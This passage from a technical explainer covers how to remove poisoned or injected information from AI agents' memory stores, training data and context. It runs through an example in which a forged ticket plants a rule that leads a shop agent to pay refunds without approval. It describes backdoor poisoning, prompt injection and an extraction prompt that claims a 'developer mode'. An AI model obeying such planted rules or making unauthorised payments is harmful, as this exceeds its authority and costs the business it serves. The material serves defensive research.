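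Removing records in groups would catch both the note and its summary, but even 20 records can form more than a million groups. Tracking which source each memory came from would narrow the search by grouping the two.

The tests by Tan and colleagues were also easier than a real investigation in one way. The auditor had no list of poisoned records, but the function *h* detected harm by checking for the attack's own answer letters or its chosen product. The shop could write a comparable test, since every unapproved payment is a violation, but writing one would be much harder for an agent whose advice had become slightly biased. The team measured only attacked queries, so the results don't show how much useful memory the audit deleted.

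Other defences try to spot bad memories before anyone has reported harm. *A-MemGuard*, which *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses as a baseline, compares the reasoning that different retrieved memories lead to and filters out memories that depart from the consensus. When Ahad and colleagues tested it on their policy documents, it caught 7 of 14 planted documents but also blocked 8 of 10 legitimate ones. The consensus is also unreliable when most of the retrieved records repeat the same false rule.

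### Tracing a habit to its training examples

For the weights, the equivalent of removing one memory and rerunning the agent would be retraining the model without one example. Testing each of 50,000 examples this way would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of those runs from the trained model, without retraining it.

Let *L*(*z*) be the loss on an example *z*, which for the shop's agent is −log *p*θ(*y* | *x*), and let **H** be the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. If training had given example *z*ᵢ a little extra weight ε, the final weights would have shifted by about −ε **H**⁻¹∇*L*(*z*ᵢ). Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on the affected case *z*, and dividing by ε, gives the influence:

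Infl(*z*ᵢ, *z*) = −∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*ᵢ)

A negative value means the training example lowered the loss on the affected case and so supported the bad output. The estimate is rough for large networks because engineers have to approximate the matrix **H**, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights.

In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a leading approximation, EK-FAC, often pointed to the wrong examples. Their method needs only one affected case to start, and measures how each training example's influence changes when they alter that case. They take an image that the poisoned model misclassifies, give it a random label, and blur, rotate or recolour it. This breaks the link between the trigger and the wrong label, so the poisoned training examples lose their influence on the output. Clean examples show no consistent change. They repeat this with many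 alterations and flag a training example if its influence drops sharply in nearly all of them. Engineers then retrain the model without the flagged examples or use an unlearning method to remove their effect.

The team tried three attacks on each of two image datasets. After retraining, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six settings, while the best competing methods achieved this in three. However, the method flagged many clean images too. In one setting, it found all 125 poisoned images and discarded about 4,200 clean ones, so only 2.9% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Test accuracy barely fell because the dataset had 50,000 images, but a shop with a few hundred refund transcripts could lose most of what it wanted the model to learn.

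When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified test image, they failed to remove one of the attacks from a model trained on the smaller set of classes. This suggests that the shop should start from a case in which the new model pays without approval, not from the forged ticket. But *Δ-Influence* covers only image classifiers, and an agent's transcript has no obvious equivalent of a rotated photograph. Engineers could try rewording the customer's request and replacing the payment with a request for approval, but they would have to test whether this works.

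### When only part of the poison is found

Suppose the engineer finds 80 of the 100 training examples that taught the refund habit and retrains the model without them. The other 20 stay in the training data and can teach the habit again. Retraining from scratch without the deleted data is the gold standard in privacy work because the person who asks for deletion specifies what to remove, but nobody in the shop has a complete list of the examples behind the habit.

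Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) formalised this difference in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. Let *S* be the training data, *S*ₘ the manipulated part, *S*f the identified portion of *S*ₘ, and *A* the training procedure. Retraining without the identified data gives the model *A*(*S* − *S*f), but the desired model is *A*(*S* − *S*ₘ). The two coincide only if the identified share, |*S*f| / |*S*ₘ|, is 1. Below that, a method can match retraining perfectly and still reproduce the damage. More computing power doesn't help, because the method lacks information about the remaining manipulated examples.

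In one experiment, researchers put a small white patch on 500 of 50,000 training images and gave them all the same wrong label. The model learned to assign that label to any image with the patch. They then retrained it from scratch without the poisoned images they had identified, a random share of the 500 that they varied from 10% to 100%. Retraining brought no improvement when that share was below 80%. Removing 80% leaves 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the data. The researchers saw similar trends in tests that started with only 0.2% of the data poisoned.

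The result depended on the kind of error. When the team swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs, each additional share of bad examples removed made retraining more effective. Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method that shrinks the weights that matter most to the identified examples, removed the white-patch attack with only 10% of the poison identified, but did nothing to correct the label confusion. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights were extremely important for the patch, while the label confusion was spread more widely, which likely explains the difference. The method also lowered overall accuracy by about nine percentage points on one dataset.

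*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the 80% figure as a general limit of existing methods, but later experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the limit varies by attack. For an attack that hides a faint pattern across the whole image, they had to find nearly all the poison. For the Witches' Brew attack, retraining without the 19% of the poison they had found ended the attack, while removing the other 81% left it fully effective. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the successful removal also took out more than 2,800 clean images. Still, it shows that the number of examples found can matter less than which ones they are.

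No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the share of poisoned examples identified in a language model's training data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) comes close. It detects poisoned examples in text summarisation models, then adjusts the weights to increase the loss on those examples, stopping if the summaries get much worse. The update uses only the examples the detector found, so the paper doesn't settle what happens when the detector misses some. It is therefore unknown whether an agent's refund habit would behave like the white patch or the swapped labels. Unlearning methods can also fail when engineers know every poisoned example.

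Given this uncertainty, the shop has reason to flag too many transcripts rather than too few. Li and colleagues found that retraining still worked well when some clean examples were wrongly flagged, whereas missed poison can undo it. The engineer could replace every refund transcript from the month with new ones that follow the policy.

*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for cases where the original training data is no longer available. It uses a small substitute set that shows the same kind of error to find a correction to the weights, and it nearly eliminated backdoor triggers with little loss of performance. In the shop, engineers could write sample dialogues in which an agent pays without approval, but they would first have to know which habit they were looking for.

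## Clearing a bad item from the context

If the tests trace the unapproved refunds to an open session, the engineer has the easiest of the three places to clean, because the harness can send a different text with the next call. Suppose Monday's session is still running. It has reached turn 20, the forged ticket arrived in turn 15, and someone has just recognised the forgery. The engineer has five options:

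| Operation | What it removes | Useful work lost | What stays in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start afresh | The whole conversation | All 20 turns, with any plans and corrections in them | Only what the harness loads into every session |
| Branch from before the ticket | Turns 15 to 20 | Six turns, including work unrelated to the ticket | The 14 turns from before the ticket |
| Cut out the passage | The text of the notice | None directly | The agent's replies, plans and tool calls based on the notice |
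| Compact the history into a summary | The original wording of the turns | Every detail the summary omits | The refund rule, if the summary includes it |
| Tell the model to disregard the notice | Nothing | None directly | The notice, everything based on it, and the new instruction |

### Starting afresh or branching

A fresh start clears the context completely, as long as the memory store doesn't put the refund note straight back. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compares models that have adopted a false claim in conversation with the same models in a fresh context. Pooled across models, the odds of a correct answer with the full history were 0.055 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.130). A model that is right 80% of the time in a fresh context would be right about 18% of the time with the history. The effect varied between models. The fresh prompt also told them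 to answer from their own knowledge, so the history may not account for the whole difference.

Starting a fresh context discards the rest of the conversation, including any evidence that had corrected the false claim, as the same paper points out, and the agent's plan. *Plans Don't Persist* (2026) finds that standard agents carry a plan forward only as text in the context. The engineer can copy a plan into the new session, but only after checking that the agent wrote it before reading the ticket.

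Branching keeps the turns before the ticket. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, show why this is safe. They write the agent's state after turn *t* as *R*ₜ = *F*(*R*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where *o*ₜ is the new input and *F* stands for the model and harness together. If the bad item arrives in turn τ, every state before τ is the same as it would be without the item, because the inputs are the same. Each state from τ onwards depends on the one before it, so nobody can certify a later turn as clean without showing which parts of the state it used.

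The harness can recover the later work by returning to the end of turn 14, resending the later inputs without the forged notice, and having the model generate its turns again. This method, called selective replay, takes *T* − τ + 1 turns, where *T* is the length of the session, so the shop needs 6 turns instead of 20. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can use fewer turns in the worst case.

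They report that replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, against 1,235 for a rerun of the whole session. But a rerun that reused the cached part before the bad item, as ordinary serving systems do, recomputed 202. Replay recomputed fewer because half of the turns after the bad item were unrelated to it and the harness could identify them. Without such turns, the two methods recompute the same number of tokens.

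Replay also keeps the later inputs fixed. If the forger wrote "Thanks for the quick refund!" in turn 17, the harness would send that message to an agent that hasn't paid a refund in the replay. A payment that has already gone out has to be corrected outside the context.

Some research agents automatically roll back when they have settled on a claim too early. *DeepRewind* (2026) combines such rollback with a check before the agent commits to a claim. Together, the rollback and the check produced modest average gains of 3.6 percentage points in recall and 3.1 in precision.

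### The agent's own later turns

Deleting only the notice keeps the rest of the agent's work, but it may not stop the agent from paying small refunds without approval. After reading the notice, the agent wrote "This refund is under $500, so I can pay it directly" and called the payment tool. That message and the tool call are still in the context, so the model is likely to follow their example and make another such payment even without the notice.

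Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this effect with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and each turn the models had to look up a word and add its number to a running sum. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even though models got credit for adding the right number to a wrong total. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after an error-free history but also got worse as the errors increased. Removing earlier turns reduced the problem, while prompting the models to check each answer didn't fully solve it.

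Qwen3 models that reason before answering were an exception. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. This is only partly reassuring for the shop, because an agent handling a customer's case has good reason to look back at what it did before. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied harmful actions from stored case histories. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models don't recover after a wrong turn in a conversation.

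An engineer therefore has to remove the restatements too. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested this in Terrarium, an environment where several agents coordinate through shared message boards. Some agents falsely claimed that a participant in a meeting was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which another agent had accepted the claim, edited the conversation and asked that agent again:

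| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most influential message | 50% |
| Randomly chosen messages, as many as in the last row | 41% |
| The messages a scoring method picked out | 2% |

The last treatment also raised correct answers from 18% to 80%. The scoring method used a separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, to estimate how much each message contributed to the false answer. These results concern behaviour, and they show that finding one copy of a claim helps little when several messages repeat it.

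Restatements can be hard to recognise. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot that they live in Paris. Deleting that message and the chatbot's reply isn't enough, because two later replies still reveal where the user lives. Ohrimenko also found that deleting a single prompt in Google's Gemini left its information in later replies. These are failures of secrecy, but a refund rule can survive deletion in the same way.

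A later step can also depend on a withdrawn item without containing any trace of it. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, describes an agent that searches for hotels, then filters them by location and then by rating. The user then asks for a hotel near the airport instead. A model that judges each step separately may keep the rating results because the rating requirement hasn't changed, but those results cover hotels in the wrong area. Chowdhury avoids this error by having the model classify the user's change once. Ordinary software then marks every dependent step as stale.

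### What each repair left behind

Yao and colleagues compared several repairs on the same sessions. They adapted 280 episodes from three test suites for agents and ran them mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards. In each episode, a target such as a home address entered the session through memory or a tool result, and the agent then used it in an answer and often in a summary or a plan. After the repair, the researchers made an ordinary request and checked whether the target appeared in the answer, a tool call or a new memory. In a smaller set of episodes, they also asked the agent six probing questions.

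A separate test measured behaviour by having the agent choose between two nearly equivalent providers after a user had ruled one out and then revoked that preference.

| Repair | Leaks on an ordinary request | Leaks under six probes | Avoids the excluded provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Cut the source passage | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
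| Blank out the exact words everywhere | 0% | Not reported | 100% |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Rerun the whole session without the target | 0% | 0% | 32% |

The ranges cover the three suites. The two leak columns concern secrecy, and the last column concerns influence on behaviour. The agent made the choice that matched the revoked preference in 80% of episodes, compared with 32% for an agent that never saw the preference. The difference of 48 percentage points is large, but Yao and colleagues overstate the effect by describing the full 80% as episodes in which the agent still acted on the revoked preference.

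Blanking out the exact words produced a perfect score on leaks but did not improve the agent's behaviour. The agent had paraphrased the preference in its own notes, so a search for the original wording missed it. When the researchers also blanked out the excluded brand's name, the rate fell to 35%, close to that of a clean agent, but an engineer rarely knows in advance which words the agent will use.

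The team also tried removing the source and everything derived from it, without replay. The leaks stopped, but the agent was left with no summary or plan, so its next actions still differed from a clean agent's.

### Residue in the key-value cache

Some software edits the model's saved calculations instead of the text. Traces of the notice can remain in those calculations even after all of its words have been removed.

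A language model processes text in layers. Every layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, all of them lists of numbers. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones.
2. It turns the results into weights *a*ᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1.
3. It adds the weighted average of the values to the token's own numbers: *h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ + Σⱼ≤ᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ.
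4. The next layer computes its own queries, keys and values from *h*ᵢ′.

The serving system can reuse a token's keys and values from the key-value cache because later tokens never change them. But from the second layer on, those keys and values contain information from earlier tokens.

A toy model makes this visible. Take the words "refunds exempt today", treat each as one token, and suppose "exempt" is the bad one. Let a single number stand for how much a token carries of the exemption, starting at 6 for "exempt" and 0 for the other two. The model has two layers, uses each token's number as its value, and gives equal weight to every token it attends to. The cache then holds these values:

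| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| refunds | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| exempt | 6 | 6 + (0 + 6)/2 = 9 |
| today | 0 | 0 + (0 + 6 + 0)/3 = 2 |

The word "today" has nothing to do with refunds, but its entry in layer 2 is 2 because the model averaged in "exempt" when computing it.

The engineer deletes both entries for "exempt", and the model reads a new token, "pay", which starts at 0. In layer 1, "pay" averages three zeros and stays at 0. In layer 2, it averages 0 from "refunds", 2 from "today" and its own 0, and ends at about 0.67. Without the deletion, it would have ended at about 4.6. If the system had also recomputed "today" without "exempt", it would have ended at 0, so the remaining 0.67 comes from "exempt" even though that word no longer has an entry in the cache. A real model has many more layers and learns its weights, so the share that remains may be much smaller or much larger.

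Yao and colleagues deleted only the target's entries in 30 episodes from each suite. The target still leaked in 13% of episodes in one suite, 63% in another and 93% in the third. The agent's actions also differed more from a clean agent's than they did without any deletion (0.47 against 0.38 on the paper's distance measure). The researchers attribute this to the gap in the middle of the saved state.

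The team attributes the leaks to the model having computed the surrounding entries while attending to the target. But those entries included the agent's own answers, summaries and plans, some of which restated the target. The leaks stopped when the team removed these as well. The test therefore doesn't show how much a model can recover from an unrelated token like "today".

An engineer who edits the text and resends it normally avoids the problem, because serving systems reuse saved entries only up to the first difference between the old and new text and recompute everything after it. The problem can arise when software edits the cache directly or reuses a saved block after different text. Lin and colleagues mention KVUse, a recommender system that saves the key-value state of a user's profile and reuses it across requests with different beginnings. An operator who corrected a profile would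 have to rebuild its saved state from the corrected text.

### Compacting the history

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the harness can have a model summarize the old turns and send the summary in their place. If the forged notice is still in the context then, the summary is a derived artifact. A good summary keeps open tasks, decisions and constraints so that the work can continue, and an injected instruction such as "refunds under $500 need no approval" looks just like a constraint. As with the note in the memory store, shortening also tends to drop the words that show where the rule came from, so the model receives the rule as part of its own working notes.

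Yao and colleagues measured how leaks increase as the agent writes more items based on the target. Cutting the source passage left no leaks when the agent hadn't yet written any. Once it had written an answer, a plan and a summary, the target leaked in 33% to 97% of episodes even after the passage was cut.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models, describes how a false belief can affect a long task. The model was playing an old Pokémon game in which a thirsty guard blocks the way. In later remakes, the player has to bring him an item called TEA. The item doesn't exist in the original game, but the model became fixated on it. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for cases in which goals, summaries and other parts of the context contain misinformation about the game. Nobody planted this misinformation, but it could take a very long time to undo, and it led to odd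 strategies. In one, the model let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would take it to the nearest Pokémon Center, which cost half its money, when it could have walked out.

The report gives no figures on how often this happened. The TEA belief probably came from what the model had learned in training about the remakes. If so, a clean context would have helped only until the model produced the same idea again.

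Dropping old turns without a summary isn't safe either. Ohrimenko gave a model only the last five messages of a conversation. The user stated their location in the first message. That message had left the window by the time the model wrote the conversation's eighth message, but the eighth still contained the location. The model had used the first message to write the fourth, which was still in the window.

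The engineer should therefore remove the notice and the turns based on it before compacting the history. If the harness has already compacted it, she needs the log from before that point so that a model can write a new summary from the remaining turns. Without that log, she can only edit the summary by hand or start afresh.

### Telling the model to disregard it

Most users of a hosted chatbot can't edit its context freely, so they ask it to forget the bad item. Let *c* be the sound part of the context, *b* the bad item and *d* the instruction to disregard it. Retraction would require outputs *y* with the probabilities *p*(*y* | *c*), but the model computes *p*(*y* | *c*, *b*, *d*). The instruction adds text without removing *b*. The attention weights on *b* may become small but not zero, and *d* itself refers to *b*. Training can teach a model to behave as if *b* weren't there, but this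 only suppresses *b* and may fail on a different question.

The experiments by Yao and colleagues show such a failure. After an instruction to forget, agents in one suite leaked nothing on ordinary requests, but only because those requests never called for the target. Under the six probes, agents leaked the target in every episode of all three suites. Asking "What were you told to forget?" was enough to reveal it in at least 87% of cases. These leaks are failures of secrecy, but the behavioural result matters more for the shop, because agents told to forget the preference avoided the excluded provider just as often as agents without the instruction. That test had only 30 preference episodes, and a larger model may follow the instruction better.

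Larger tests on other models also suggest that models have trouble ignoring information in a conversation. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of about 2,000 conversations in which a model should ignore some information and keep using the rest. Advanced models struggled when there was something to ignore, though they did well otherwise. A better memory for the conversation didn't make a model better at ignoring parts of it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the strongest models tested leaked a substantial fraction of what they should have suppressed.

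Correcting a statement weakens its influence but may not end it. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tests each of eight models on 214 pairs of dialogues. In one dialogue of each pair, an early statement still held, and in the other, a later turn had replaced it. The researchers masked the early statement and measured how much the model's support for it dropped. On average, support dropped by 14.66 on the paper's scale when the statement still held and by 6.31 when it had been replaced, so the outdated statement kept about 43% of its influence.

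*Unable to Forget* (2025) finds that a model's accuracy in retrieving an item falls log-linearly with the number of similar items before it, so each doubling lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. A model is therefore more likely to miss a correction after fifty restatements of the false rule than after one.

An agent's reply to a correction is poor evidence of whether the correction worked. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged a correction in 93.5% of coding tasks but revised their work in only 86.4%. In writing tasks, they acknowledged it in 84.0% and revised their work in 94.3%. The paper also tested summaries, step-by-step reasoning and an explicit record of the dialogue's current state, but none eliminated contamination from the earlier version.

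Researchers disagree on whether telling a model not to mention something can be worse than saying nothing about it. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that "do not mention X" could prime a model to produce X, more strongly when long or related text followed the instruction. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) looked for the concept in the models' internal states and mostly found less of it after a prohibition than after a plain mention. In both cases, the level was still far above that for text that never mentioned the concept, which is the level retraction has to reach.

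A model can also overreact when told to disregard something in its context. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested a tool description whose wording made models rate a task as less aversive. When the researchers told the models to treat this wording as cosmetic, Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings by about as much, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool altogether. A shop agent that reacted like Opus might stop paying refunds, including those a manager has approved.

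## Deleting a record from a memory store

If the tests trace the unapproved refunds to the memory store, the engineer looks up the refund note's ID and calls the store's delete function. Searches then stop returning the note. This is logical deletion, which takes a record out of use but may leave its contents on disk. Physical deletion removes the contents too. Logical deletion is enough for the shop, which only needs to keep the note out of the context. Alice's door code needs physical deletion, because a thief with access to the disk could read the code without using the search function.

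### What the delete function leaves on disk

A memory store typically keeps a note's text in a database table and its embedding in a separate index. Many indexes use a design called HNSW, which links each embedding to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts at one embedding and follows the links towards the query. Removing an embedding would break links that other searches rely on, so the database usually just marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results.

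*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested what remains after a record is deleted from a vector database. The researchers loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into one such database, ChromaDB, and deleted 500 of them in the normal way. ChromaDB returned nothing for the deleted passages, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings from the index file, almost unchanged. The HNSW index they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function at all. Their evidence for a third system, Weaviate, is indirect. Its files grew after the deletion instead of shrinking.

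Software can partly translate an embedding back into text. One off-the-shelf tool recovered about a quarter of the personal names and almost half of the place names from deleted entries about living people, but almost nothing from real hospital notes. These results concern secrecy against an attacker who can read the storage files directly.

An embedding marked as deleted may also have a small effect on behaviour, because searches still pass through it on the way to other records, although the text of the deleted note stays out of the context. In a test with 1,000 embeddings and queries placed close to the deleted ones, 95% of the result lists differed from those of an index that no longer contained the deleted embeddings. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since software builds HNSW indexes partly at random.

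To remove the embedding itself, the store has to rebuild or clean up the index, which may take a while. Azure Cognitive Search cleans up deleted entries as the index grows with new documents, according to Microsoft's support answer on deleting documents from the service. EdgeVec, a small vector database in alpha release, has a default rebuild threshold of 30% deleted entries. In a store with 1,000 notes, the refund note could stay in such an index until the shop had deleted 299 others.

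The text of a deleted record can also survive, because a database frees the row's space but may leave the old bytes in the file until new data overwrites them. Ameur and colleagues list these free pages among the places where deleted memories persist, along with index files, backups and the history table they found in mem0. Encrypting the records and destroying the key avoids much of the work of cleaning these places, but Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that the key can also survive in a free page if the system only deletes its row.

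After the engineer deletes the shop's note, these copies may remain in or around the store:

| Copy | How long it stays | Can it influence the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The note's text in free database pages | Until new data overwrites it | No |
| The note's embedding in the index | Until the store rebuilds or cleans up the index | Only by changing which other records a search finds |
| The old text in a history table, if the store has one | Until someone clears the table | Only if the harness reads that table |
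| The note and its embedding in backups | Until someone deletes the backups | Only if someone restores one |
| The weekly summary and its embedding | Until someone removes or rewrites the summary | Yes, as soon as a search for a small refund returns it |

The engineer can purge the first four copies and still see the agent pay without approval.

### Five ways to delete, tested on planted codes

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues from the software company Workday measured how often a summary reveals something the user has deleted. They planted random codes in users' past conversations, in sentences such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". They then measured Personalization Recall, the share of questions about earlier conversations that the agent answers correctly, and Adversarial Extraction Rate, the share of codes that the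 agent repeats word for word to an attacker. The attacker asks for the code directly, asks what the agent remembers about the user, or tells it to print its memory in a supposed developer mode.

Before any deletion, an agent running Gemma 3 12B with raw messages in its memory had a recall of 57% and an extraction rate of 73%. When the memory held only key facts drawn from the messages, recall fell to 52% and extraction to 29%. Retrieving more records helped both the user and the attacker. With raw messages, retrieving six records instead of one raised recall from 46% to 66% and extraction from 47% to about 90%.

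The researchers then had the system delete the codes in five ways, starting with a control that deletes nothing, and reran the attacks. They did this for only 50 conversation histories per model. The table shows how many codes an attacker could still extract from the memory of key facts:

| Deletion mode | What the system does | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Leaves everything in place | 21% | 20% |
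| Raw only | Scrubs the original message, but keeps its old embedding and the derived facts | 21% | 22% |
| Raw plus re-summarizing | Scrubs the message, recomputes its embedding and derives the facts again from the clean text | 0% | 0% |
| Full purge | Scrubs messages and derived facts, recomputes the embeddings and drops empty records | 0% | 0% |
| Tombstone | Replaces the code with a redaction mark everywhere and recomputes the embeddings | 0% | 0% |

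Scrubbing only the original message made no measurable difference, because the codes could still be extracted from the facts derived from it. When the memory held only raw messages, scrubbing them removed every code.

These results concern secrecy, and they probably make the shop's task look easier than it is. Summaries tend to drop details like a random code but keep ones like a refund rule. An exact search can also find every copy of a code, but it would miss the paraphrased rule in the weekly summary. The Workday team acknowledges that its word-for-word test can't detect paraphrased facts, and the team didn't check embeddings or caches for traces. The results also don't show how much useful memory the agent lost, because the researchers reran only the attacks after each deletion.

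### Marking a fact as superseded

Some stores, such as Kumiho, keep withdrawn facts but leave them out of ordinary searches. Withdrawing a fact because a newer one replaces it is called supersession.

The first step is to identify facts that answer the same question. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a system that assigns each fact to a slot, such as a user's food preference. It marks an older fact as superseded only if an active fact fills the same slot, and links the old fact to the new one. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) shows why similarity and age aren't enough. A user's new food preference should replace the old one, but a catering choice for an office party should not replace it. The two pairs of records can have the same similarity, age and category, so a rule that uses only those features will treat both pairs alike and get one wrong.

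*MEMOIR* (2026) selects a pair of records for review if their cosine similarity is at least 0.85 and a simple detector finds signs of a contradiction. A model then judges the pair under three different prompts, and the newer record wins if at least two of the three verdicts favour it. The procedure has passed software tests but has not yet been evaluated at realistic scale.

For a false fact, the store also has to record when the fact was true separately from when the agent believed it. *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning*, by Zep, a company that sells a memory service for agents, describes a scheme that records when each fact became true, when it stopped being true, and when the system learned of each change. The forged refund rule was never in force. If the store recorded the day of the correction as the day the rule ended, an agent reviewing the month's refunds could conclude that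 those refunds followed the policy in force at the time.

Supersession often suits error retraction better than erasure. The engineer can still read the false rule, look for refunds that relied on it, and reverse the decision if the notice turns out to be genuine. She can also see what the rule displaced. Suppose the forged notice caused the store to mark the real approval policy as invalid. In Zep's system, deleting the forged source does not make the policy valid again. The engineer has to reset the policy's dates herself, or the agent will have no approval rule at all, whereas an agent that never saw the ticket would still have the real one. In a store that overwrites old facts, the policy would be gone. The description of Zep's system comes from the company's own article, which reports no tests of how well such repairs work.

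Supersession would be the wrong choice for Alice's door code because it leaves the old value readable in storage. *LEDGER* (2026) therefore separates deletion from updating. After a deletion, the memory must never return the fact, even in answer to a question about the past. The system accepts an update only if the new value's source is at least as trusted as the current value's source. In the shop, this rule would have kept a customer's ticket from replacing a manager's policy.

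The mark must also be on the record that the agent retrieves. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a case in which an agent wrote a memory on day 31 and a new record replaced the memory's source on day 68. The memory's wording stays the same, and an agent making a decision on day 79 learns of the change only if it uses one of its limited number of checks on that memory. Likewise, flagging the forged ticket in the ticket system would not change the agent's refund note.

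### From a request to a deletion

Delete functions generally need exact identifiers. For example, the command in AWS's *Deleting vectors from a vector index* takes a list of keys. But a shop manager is more likely to write "Forget what that ticket said about refunds." Software then has to recognise this as a deletion request, search for matching records, decide which ones the manager means and pass their identifiers to the delete function.

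A deletion request can fail at the first step. A basic retrieval system that Xie and colleagues tested has no way to delete, so it stores the request like any other message. If the manager had written "Forget that refunds under $500 need no approval", the store would now hold another copy of the rule. *LEDGER* compares its own system with others whose delete operation accepts only identifiers, so that operation can't remove a fact when the request only describes it.

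A search for records to delete can return too few or too many. LangMem, which Xie and colleagues also tested, can delete notes during a conversation, but only those that its search has just returned. A narrow search for the manager's words might find the refund note but miss the summary. A broad search might also return the real approval policy, and the model might delete that too.

### What Bemula measures

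Xie and colleagues designed their benchmark, Bemula, to detect both kinds of error. It has 50 simulated conversations, each spread over several sessions, with 135 requests to forget something and 1,742 test questions. Each conversation has a control version that replaces the requests with small talk and keeps all other turns the same. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could state that fact after the control version. Otherwise, a system that never stored anything would get a perfect score.

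After each conversation, the testers ask about the deleted facts and about three facts that nobody asked to delete. They also check whether the system can learn a new fact of the same kind, as the shop's agent should if the finance department later announces a real exemption. Finally, they try to extract the deleted facts with five types of attack, including role play and yes-or-no guesses. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the underlying model, the scores in per cent were:

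| System | Stored | Removed | Preserved | Relearned | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation in context | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 98.2 | 27.6 |
| Basic retrieval | 75.9 | 14.7 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 12.9 |
| LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 78.9 | 25.6 |
| mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 4.7 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 88.6 | 24.7 |
| LightMem | 92.9 | 17.9 | 88.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
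| SimpleMem | 93.3 | 16.1 | 82.7 | 90.4 | 18.7 |

Most of the systems had no working way to delete a stored record on request. LightMem updates its records only offline, after the conversation. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation once and never edits the result, while A-MEM can rewrite a note but not delete it. mem0 can delete records, but its model rarely did so. LangMem removed the most, but it also lost facts that no request had mentioned, including a user's street address. Its preservation score of 20% exaggerates the over-deletion, because preservation questions count toward the score only if the system also answered them correctly after the control version, and LangMem had trouble storing facts in the first place. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the underlying model, LangMem removed 40.6% and preserved 74.0%.

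Xie and colleagues emphasise that no system fully satisfied more than 1.5% of the requests (2 out of 135). This measure is very strict, because a system must get every question about the request right, as well as all three preservation questions. Requests have between seven and eight extraction questions on average. An extraction score of 4.7% for mem0 doesn't mean that the other 95.3% of attacks succeeded, because an attack counts as resisted only if it worked after the control version.

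The testers wanted to know what a system does when a user just asks it to delete something, so they never called a delete function themselves. The scores are therefore little help to an engineer who already has the refund note's ID. They also mainly measure secrecy, since most of the questions test whether the agent reveals a deleted fact.

Requests to replace a fact come closer to what the shop needs, and they worked better. In one, a user says that they now prefer Italian restaurants, and the testers later ask what restaurants the user likes. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new answer at least 61.9% of the time. The old value often remained in storage, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract it. Bemula tests agents only with questions and never has them make a payment, so it doesn't measure whether an agent still acts on the old value.

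## Removing what was derived from a bad record

After the engineer deletes the refund note, Friday's summary still contains the instruction to approve small refunds directly. She could check the whole store for anything that resembles the forged rule, but paraphrases are easy to miss. If the system had recorded the sources it used to make each item, she could find the summary without judging its wording.

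### The provenance graph and the closure

A record of this kind is called provenance, and it forms a graph. Each item is a node, and arrows run to it from its parents, which are the items the system used to make it. Tickets, user messages and tool results are sources, which have no parents. Parents are always older than the items made from them, so the arrows never form a loop.

The closure of a source contains the source and everything the engineer can reach from it by following arrows. If Anc(*o*) stands for all the ancestors of an item *o*, the closure of a source *s* is

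Cl(*s*) = {*s*} ∪ {*o* : *s* ∈ Anc(*o*)}

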